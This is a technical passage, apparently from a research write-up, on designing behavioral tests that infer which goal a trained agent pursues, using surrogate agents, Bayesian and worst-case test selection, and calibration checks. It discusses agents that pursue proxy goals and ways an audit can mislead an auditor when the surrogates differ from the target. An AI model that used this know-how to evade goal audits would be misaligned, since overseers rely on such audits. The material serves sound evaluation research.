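Suppose another test has the same 90% and 10% frequencies, but runs that are exceptional in Test 2 are no more likely than others to be exceptional in this one. Left turns in both tests then give odds of 81 to 1, and the pair provides 0.742 bits. The earlier figure of 729 to 1 would be correct for three tests that are independent in this way.

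Showing that exceptions in the two tests are unrelated takes many surrogates, because if they are unrelated, only 1 run in 100 is exceptional in both, and a small group will rarely include one. If the true figure is 5 in 100, two left turns have a probability of 0.85 for lines and 0.05 for yellow, so the odds are 17 to 1 instead of 81 to 1. Ten surrogates per goal are too few to distinguish these cases, so it is safer to choose tests that differ in obvious ways, such as their colors, layouts and objects, and to claim lower odds than the product of the odds from each test.

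Varied tests also help when comparing language models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) rates how reliably agent benchmarks rank the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions, and some models gain more from a particular scaffold than others. More tasks don't average this out, and the paper estimates that even unlimited similar tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability by at most 0.097. For ranking models across diverse tasks, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

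### A test that identifies the run

Sometimes the best next test reveals nothing about the goal. Suppose half the surrogates for each goal start from pretrained network A and half from network B. In Test 1, the surrogates from A turn left and those from B turn right, whatever their goal. In a new test, Test 5, the goal affects surrogates from A and surrogates from B in opposite ways.

| Surrogates | Test 1 | Test 5 |
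|---|---|---|
| Line, network A | Left | Left |
| Yellow, network A | Left | Right |
| Line, network B | Right | Right |
| Yellow, network B | Right | Left |

Tests 1 and 5 each give no information about the goal on their own, because half the surrogates for each goal turn left. But after Test 1 the tester knows which network the target came from, and Test 5 then identifies the goal with certainty, so the two tests together provide 1 bit.

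A tester who always picks the test that immediately gives the most information about the goal would skip both of those tests in favor of any test that gives 0.01 bits. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, show how many extra tests this rule can require. Put in terms of goals and runs, their example has many candidate goals and two kinds of run for each. With 1,024 goals, 11 tests are enough if the first identifies the kind of run. A tester following the rule skips that test and checks the goals one at a time, which takes about 500 tests on average. With eight goals, both approaches take about four tests, so the rule may add few tests when there are few candidate goals.

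Their alternative, EC², considers every pair of surrogates with different goals and picks the test that is expected to eliminate the most pairs. An outcome eliminates a pair if it rules out at least one member. Ten line surrogates and ten yellow ones make 100 pairs. Test 1 leaves five surrogates of each kind, which make 25 pairs, so it eliminates 75. Test 5 would then eliminate the rest. Test 2 eliminates 91 pairs the first time and none when repeated.

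If the available tests can eventually identify the goal, EC² needs on average at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times as many tests as the best possible strategy, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely surrogate. With 20 equally likely surrogates, this limit is about seven. If no test like Test 5 exists, Test 1 is useless, but EC² still gives it credit for 75 pairs and so ranks it above Test 3, which gets credit for 52.

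EC² assumes that each surrogate always does the same thing in a given test. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) shows that an obvious extension to random behavior, reweighting the pairs by Bayes' rule, can score a coin flip above an informative test. In the paper's example, the coin flip scores 0.18 and the informative test 0.112. The paper's own algorithm, ECED, subtracts a correction so that a coin flip scores zero.

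These methods may not be worth the extra effort in practice. Golovin and colleagues simulated people choosing between gambles and tried to identify which of four economic theories each person followed. A fast approximation to EC² clearly beat information gain when every theory had fixed parameters. When the parameters could vary, which is closer to the problem of run spread, information gain did slightly better.

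A simpler option is to score tests in pairs. 100 candidate tests make 4,950 pairs. If every surrogate has already taken every test, the tester can score all the pairs without further runs. This would find Tests 1 and 5. But with so many pairs, checking the best-scoring one on new surrogates matters even more than for single tests.

### Learning the spread from earlier individuals

Researchers who test people face a similar problem, since each new participant differs from the others but probably not in entirely new ways. Kim, Pitt and colleagues (2014), in *A Hierarchical Adaptive Approach to Optimal Experimental Design*, use earlier participants' results to choose better tests for the next one. If $\theta_n$ describes the $n$th person and $y_n$ is that person's results, then

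$$p(\theta_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_n) \propto p(y_n \mid \theta_n)\, p(\theta_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}).$$

The last factor is the prediction for a new person, based on how much the people tested before them varied. After every trial in a session, the method updates its estimate of this person and uses it to pick the next trial. It updates its model of the population between sessions.

Kim and colleagues tried this on an eye test that measures how faint a striped pattern a person can see. They had data from 147 people, 67 of them with amblyopia (lazy eye). They treated each person in turn as new, simulated that person's answers, and used the other 146 as the earlier participants. The hierarchical method learned as much in 43 trials as 200 randomly chosen patterns would reveal without earlier data. Adaptive choice without earlier data needed 62 trials to learn the same amount, and earlier data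 without adaptive choice needed 152. The hierarchical method correctly classified 90% of amblyopic eyes after 30 trials, while adaptive choice alone needed 53 trials to reach 90%. Data from only four earlier people still helped slightly.

In agent testing, the surrogates correspond to the earlier participants and the target to the new one. Kim and colleagues mostly wanted to learn everything about each person, but a goal tester wants to learn only the agent's goal, and so would still score each test by how much information it gives about that goal.

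A model of the population also solves a practical problem with the joint likelihood. Ten left-or-right tests have 1,024 possible patterns of outcomes, but twenty deterministic surrogates can show at most twenty of them. The target will often show a pattern that no surrogate did, which gives every goal a probability of zero. Kim and colleagues avoid this by describing people with a smooth distribution that has two overlapping groups. A tester could similarly sort the surrogates for each goal into a few kinds and estimate how often each kind turns left in each test. But this treats differences between surrogates of the same kind as action noise, so if the kinds are too broad, the tester repeats, on a smaller scale, the mistake of multiplying averages.

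The tester can also use the results from one target to better estimate how common each kind of run is before examining the next.

All of this assumes that the new individual comes from the same population as the earlier ones, as it did in the simulations of the eye test.

### Holding out a surrogate

The practice targets described earlier don't have to be newly trained. Before testing the real target, a tester can use each surrogate in turn as one:

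1. Remove one surrogate from the group and treat it as the target.
2. Choose the tests and calculate the weights using only the other surrogates.
3. Run the tests on the held-out surrogate, and record the most probable goal and its stated probability.
4. Repeat for every surrogate, then check whether goals with a stated probability of about 90% are right about 90% of the time.

Choosing the tests before removing the surrogate would make the results look too good, because its behavior would have influenced the choice.

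With Test 2 and twenty surrogates, the procedure identifies the right goal for 18 of them, each time with a stated probability of 90%. It gets the two exceptions wrong. When the tester holds out the line surrogate that turns right, the nine remaining line surrogates all turn left, so the procedure gives a 100% probability that the held-out surrogate seeks yellow. The same happens in reverse for the yellow surrogate that turns left. Overall accuracy is therefore 90%, but both answers with a stated probability of 100% are wrong. Adding one to every count lowers these two probabilities to 90% and the other 18 to 83%.

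The check would also reveal the error if a tester ran Test 2 three times and multiplied the averages. The tester would state a probability of about 99.9% for the 18 ordinary surrogates and 100% for the two exceptions, but only 90% of the answers would be right.

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes a formal statistical version of this check, in which the analyst repeatedly draws a true answer from the starting probabilities, simulates data from it, and compares the inferred probabilities with the truth. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that one trial isn't enough because the inferred probabilities should match success rates only on average over the starting probabilities, not for each possible truth. A tester who starts at 70% for lines should therefore give the held-out line surrogates 70% of the total weight. If the inferred probabilities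 turn out to be wrong, the same simulations can help correct them, as *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) aims to do.

The check needs many surrogates to be precise. Being right in 18 of 20 cases is compatible with a true success rate from 68% to 99%.

Even with unlimited surrogates, the check can't show that the target resembles them. If every surrogate has an architecture or a pretrained network that the target lacks, the procedure can pass the check perfectly and still fail on the target. The check also can't detect mislabeled surrogates, because it treats their labels as the correct answers. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms* similarly warns that passing doesn't guarantee that the model is rich enough to include the truth.

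A tester can learn how much harm a mismatch does by creating one deliberately. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) simulates data from one model and analyzes them with another. A goal tester can hold out all the surrogates from one pretrained network, so that none of their close relatives remain in the group. The tester can also remove every surrogate for one goal to see what happens when the true goal is not on the list. If there were only two candidate goals, the procedure will then give the remaining one a probability of 100%, whatever the held-out agent does.

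## Choosing tests when the frequencies cannot be trusted

Every score so far treats the share of surrogates that show a behavior as the probability that the target agent will show it. That is reasonable if the target's training run is a random draw from the same population as the surrogates' runs, but developers often choose which run to keep. Yin and colleagues, for example, used the robot policy that succeeded most often under noise. If a habit found in one run out of ten helps an agent win such a comparison, the target is more than 10% likely to have it. An outside auditor may not know how the developer chose, or which architecture the target has.

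A tester can instead ignore the frequencies and consider only the set of behaviors that each goal could produce. The tester then looks for a test that works whichever of those behaviors the target has.

### Predictions without probabilities

Economists face the same problem when a theory allows several outcomes. *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (Kaido and Zhang, 2019) gives the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market. If either firm would profit alone but both would lose money together, the theory predicts that exactly one will enter, but not which one. Economists call whatever determines which firm enters the *selection mechanism*. Kaido and Zhang assume nothing about it, so it may differ from market to market or favor the same firm everywhere.

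For an agent with a given goal, the training run is the selection mechanism. In Test 4, line surrogates go left 70% or 80% of the time, and yellow surrogates 30% or 40%. We can model each turn as starting with a random draw of a number between 0 and 1. Every line-seeker goes left if the number is below 0.7 and right if it is above 0.8. Between those values, the direction depends on the training run. The tester knows the distribution of the random number but not which way the run makes the agent turn in that range, so a line-seeker's chance of going left could be anything from 70% to 80%.

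Let $\mathcal{P}_0$ and $\mathcal{P}_1$ be the sets of outcome distributions that two goals allow. Kaido and Zhang look for the decision rule that solves

$$\max_{\text{rule}} \ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_1} P(\text{reject goal 0}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_0} P(\text{reject goal 0}) \le \alpha .$$

The constraint limits the false alarm rate to $\alpha$, such as 5%, for every agent with goal 0. Within that limit, the rule must detect goal 1 as often as possible in the agent where that goal is hardest to detect.

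The solution depends on the *least favorable pair*, meaning the two distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart. In Test 4 these are 70% left for lines and 40% left for yellow. The best rule is an ordinary likelihood-ratio test between the two. Each left turn multiplies the ratio in favor of lines by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and each right turn multiplies it by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. With more than two possible outcomes, convex optimization can find the pair.

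### What the four tests guarantee

| Test | Line-seekers go left | Yellow-seekers go left | Hardest pair | Guaranteed goal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | Identical | 0 |
| 2 | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | Identical | 0 |
| 3 | 100% | 0% to 100% | 100% and 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 70% to 80% | 30% to 40% | 70% and 40% | 0.067 bits |

In Tests 1 to 3, the two sets overlap. Kaido and Zhang say that goals like these are not *robustly testable*. If the limit on false alarms is 5%, no rule is guaranteed to detect the other goal more than 5% of the time, which a tester could achieve by rejecting at random. Test 2 had the most goal information of the four, but even there no rule is guaranteed to do better than random rejection, because one line surrogate in ten behaves exactly like most of the yellow ones.

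Test 3 isn't guaranteed to give any information about the agent's goal, because a yellow-seeker may always go left. A right turn would still be evidence against a line goal, since none of the ten line surrogates ever goes right. But that evidence is weaker if the surrogates don't show everything that line-seekers do, and up to 26% of line-seekers could still go right. If 26% did, a right turn would favor yellow by only about 1.5 to 1, and the test's information about the goal would fall from 0.236 bits to 0.016.

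For the hardest pair in Test 4, uncertainty about the outcome is 0.993 bits, and it averages 0.926 bits once the goal is known. One turn therefore gives only 0.067 bits of information about the goal, but this adds up over repeated turns. The usual normal approximation gives about 27 repeats for a 5% chance of error each way. The exact number is 28, if the tester decides on lines whenever the agent goes left at least 16 times. About 17 repeats are enough for the 10% error rate that a single run of Test 2 appears to offer.

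### One training run behind every repeat

The 28-repeat calculation can safely multiply likelihood ratios across turns because of Kaido and Zhang's main theorem, even though it was an error for a tester to multiply averages over runs. If the chance draws behind the trials are independent, the least favorable pair for the whole series is the product of the pairs for single trials, however the selection is linked across trials. The worst case is therefore a line-seeker that goes left only 70% of the time in every repeat.

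Their simulations compared the robust test with a standard one that assumes a fresh, independent selection in every market. They set the limit on false alarms at 5% and let a single random draw settle all the undecided markets in a sample, much as a single training run settles a target's habits. The standard test gave false alarms in 6.4% of samples with 100 markets and 16.6% with 1,000, while the robust test stayed at about 3%. But the robust test is often stricter than necessary. When the selection was independent, its false-alarm rate with 1,000 markets was only 0.2%.

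The market example also suggests recording only what selection can't change. Selection determines which of the two firms is alone in a market, but not whether the market has one firm or two. To test whether the firms affect each other, Kaido and Zhang ignore the firms' identities and measure the share of occupied markets that have both. In their symmetric example, this share is one third if the firms don't affect each other and lower if they do. In a maze, the choice between equally short routes may depend on the training run, while the object at the end doesn't. The tester can then record only the object without losing any guaranteed accuracy.

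Some candidate goals have unknown parameters, such as how much more an agent values lines than gems. *Universal Inference for Incomplete Discrete Choice Models* (Kaido and Zhang, 2025) handles such cases by estimating the parameters on one half of the data and comparing the fit on the other half with a fixed threshold. The limit on false alarms holds for any amount of data, but because the method splits the data, the test isn't designed to be the most powerful available.

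### Rearranging the environment

Goal recognition design is the study of how to arrange an environment so that an observer can recognize an agent's goal early. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) measures an environment by its *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps that an optimal agent can take while its path still fits more than one goal. In the paper's example, a passenger enters an airport hall and heads for either the domestic or the international gates. The passenger can walk straight ahead for four steps before having to turn toward one or the other. One well-placed barrier cuts this number to zero without lengthening the shortest route to either set of gates.

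The calculation has to cover every shortest path to each goal, because the agent may take any of them. For two goals, Keren and colleagues imagine two agents, one heading for each goal, that get a tiny discount on every step they take together. The discount is too small to make either agent leave its shortest paths, so they stay together for as long as those paths allow. The number of steps they share is the worst-case distinctiveness.

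This handles ties between routes, but not a line-trained agent that chases gems, because that agent doesn't follow any shortest path to the line. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, drop the assumption of optimality and allow any model of behavior, including a neural network trained on what people did. But they compare one path per goal, which again leaves out differences between agents trained on the same reward. A tester with ten surrogates per goal could compare all 100 pairs of a line surrogate and a yellow surrogate. In Test 2, both surrogates turn the same way in 18 of those pairs, so in the worst case the test can't tell the two goals apart.

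Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017), in *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems*, instead propose expected-case distinctiveness, an average that weights each goal by its probability of being the true one. To allow for differences between training runs, a tester would have to weight the runs as well, which again requires frequencies.

### Eliminating rewards with chosen mazes

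Amin and Singh also choose their environments by the worst case. They keep the set of all rewards that fit the behavior seen so far, and after each new observation they remove the rewards under which that behavior wouldn't have been optimal. For every available environment, they find the smallest reduction in this set that could result from any remaining reward and any of its tied optimal policies. They choose the environment where this smallest reduction is largest.

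If the experimenter can build any environment, the number of experiments needed grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error as a fraction of the range of rewards. The experimenter first finds the most rewarding state by pairing up the contenders and letting the agent choose one from each pair, which halves their number with each experiment. The least rewarding state is found in the same way. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Adjusting the odds from one experiment to the next locates the state's reward, and each experiment can test all the states at once. For 100 states and an error of 1%, about 21 experiments are enough.

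Amin and Singh also tested a more realistic experimenter, who could only put up walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 mazes chosen by the experimenter, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged 0.27. With randomly generated mazes, it was 0.97 at best, and with a single maze it was above 5.

These experiments need so few mazes because each reward allows only a narrow set of policies if the agent always acts optimally. The procedure also never restores a reward it has eliminated, so it would permanently discard the true reward if a trained agent that seeks lines went for the gem in one maze.

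Kleine Buening and colleagues instead choose the environment where acting without knowing the reward would reduce performance the most, averaged over their current beliefs about the reward. This avoids using tests on differences that don't affect performance. But the average is only over rewards, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

### What training behavior can rule out

Bellot and colleagues use no surrogates and ask which actions an observer can rule out in a new environment. They assume that the agent has an internal model of the world, that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in training, and that the agent takes whichever action is best according to the model. Many models can fit the training environment equally well and still lead to different actions elsewhere.

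Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. The system has learned exactly how well each one works, and the observer has seen the same results. Its new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the training patients had. Among those 40%, everyone did well on treatment 1 and half did well on treatment 0, which gives treatment 1 a known advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 across all patients. The other 60% may differ in hidden ways, and nobody has seen how they would respond with the new blood pressure. They could raise or lower the advantage by up to 0.6. The system may therefore believe that the advantage is anything from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either treatment.

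An option can be ruled out only if the known advantage is larger than the share of cases that could go either way. With the same success rates, more than two thirds of the training patients would need to have had that blood pressure. Tests of an agent's goal are usually designed to differ from training, so most of the relevant cases could go either way.

The range widens if the system pursues a proxy for health. If the observer knows only that the proxy is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where a patient does well, the bounds become −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to health, the bounds are −1 and 1. The bounds are equally uninformative if the system learns that something about the patients has changed but not what. Observing the system in several training environments can narrow the range.

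These bounds allow for every internal model that fits, including models that no training run would produce. Surrogates narrow the set to behavior that training does produce. But the tester then has to assume that the surrogates cover everything the target might do, which Bellot and colleagues don't need to assume.

### Average or worst case

A guarantee holds however the developer chose the target, but it depends heavily on where the tester draws the boundary of each set. Suppose one line surrogate in 500 went left only 35% of the time in Test 4. The average would barely change, but the two sets would overlap and the guarantee would disappear. An agent as rare as Agent-439 could therefore make a tester reject an otherwise excellent test. The tester could leave out behaviors that occur in fewer than 1% of runs, but that would mean relying on the frequencies the method was meant to avoid.

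Training more surrogates also affects the two approaches differently. If the surrogates come from the right population, training more of them brings the average closer to the truth. More surrogates can only add to the set of observed behaviors, so the guarantee calculated from that set can only stay the same or shrink. The guarantee therefore looks best when the tester has trained too few surrogates to find the exceptions. A deliberate search for diverse policies would find more exceptions, but might also add behaviors that ordinary training never produces.

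Averaging suits a developer who can train surrogates with the target's own procedure and who didn't pick the target from a larger batch. Using the worst case suits an auditor better if they know little about the target's training, provided that tests are easy to repeat and some test like Test 4 exists. If every available test resembles Tests 1 to 3, a tester who strictly applies the worst-case rule will reject them all and learn nothing, even though Test 2 would identify the goal correctly 90% of the time if the frequencies are roughly right.

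### A floor under the average

One compromise is to rank tests by their average goal information but accept only those that would remain informative if the weights of the runs were somewhat wrong. Go and Isaac (2022) study a similar rule for wrong starting probabilities in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*. They compare two blood tests. Test A almost never misses the condition but gives a positive result for half of healthy patients, while test B is wrong about 18.4% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. If half of patients have the condition, each test provides 0.31 bits of information. If only 30% have it, A provides 0.23 bits and B provides 0.26. A doctor who suspects that the condition is rarer than assumed should therefore prefer B.

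A tester can apply the same idea to training runs by limiting how far any surrogate's weight may rise above an equal share. The table shows the lowest goal information each test can have under different limits.

| Test | Equal weights | Up to 1.5 times an equal share | Up to twice an equal share | Any weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.531 | 0.390 | 0.278 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.236 | 0.052 | 0 | 0 |
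| 4 | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Suppose the tester allows weights up to twice an equal share and requires at least 0.05 bits. Tests 2 and 4 pass, and Test 2 still ranks first. Test 3 fails because the six yellow surrogates that go left could carry all the weight, which would make yellow-seekers look exactly like line-seekers.

The floor holds only if the tester eventually interprets the outcome with the right weights. A tester who keeps using equal weights may do worse. If all yellow-seekers really go left in Test 3, testing one of them moves the tester's beliefs 0.42 bits away from the truth. In Tests 2 and 4, the beliefs still improve on average as long as none of the right weights is more than twice an equal share.

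The calculation takes little work because it reuses outcomes the tester has already recorded. Its main drawback is that it may discard good tests, such as Test 3 if the equal weights were right.

The limit on the weights is also a judgment that the surrogates can't settle. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) face the same choice in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, where their more general method allows for errors in the predictions as well as in the starting probabilities. They show that with no limit on the errors, every experiment is worthless in the worst case. They therefore limit how far the truth may lie from the model, which leads to a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The experimenter then updates more cautiously, by raising each outcome's probability to the power $\alpha$ before applying Bayes' rule. With $\alpha = 1/2$, a left turn in Test 2 gives odds of 3 to 1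 for lines instead of 9 to 1. The method becomes the ordinary average as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and gives no information as $\alpha$ approaches 0. Abdulsamad and colleagues describe the choice of $\alpha$ as a modeling decision, like the choice of starting probabilities.

With $\alpha = 1/2$, the four tests score 0, 0.32, 0.17 and 0.06 bits. The ranking is the same as under the ordinary average, so this general form of caution wouldn't reveal the problem with Test 3. Re-weighting the runs does, because it accounts for the particular way the frequencies might be wrong.

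The limit should depend on how the surrogates are related. In the earlier example with two pretrained networks, each goal had one surrogate from the second network. Test 2's goal information fell to zero when that surrogate got five times an equal share, so a tester using a limit of two would have missed the problem. When surrogates share a pretrained network or an architecture, the tester should re-weight them as a group instead of individually.

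Re-weighting the surrogates cannot give any probability to a behavior that none of them showed, so the tester still has to add a small probability for unseen outcomes before calculating the floor.
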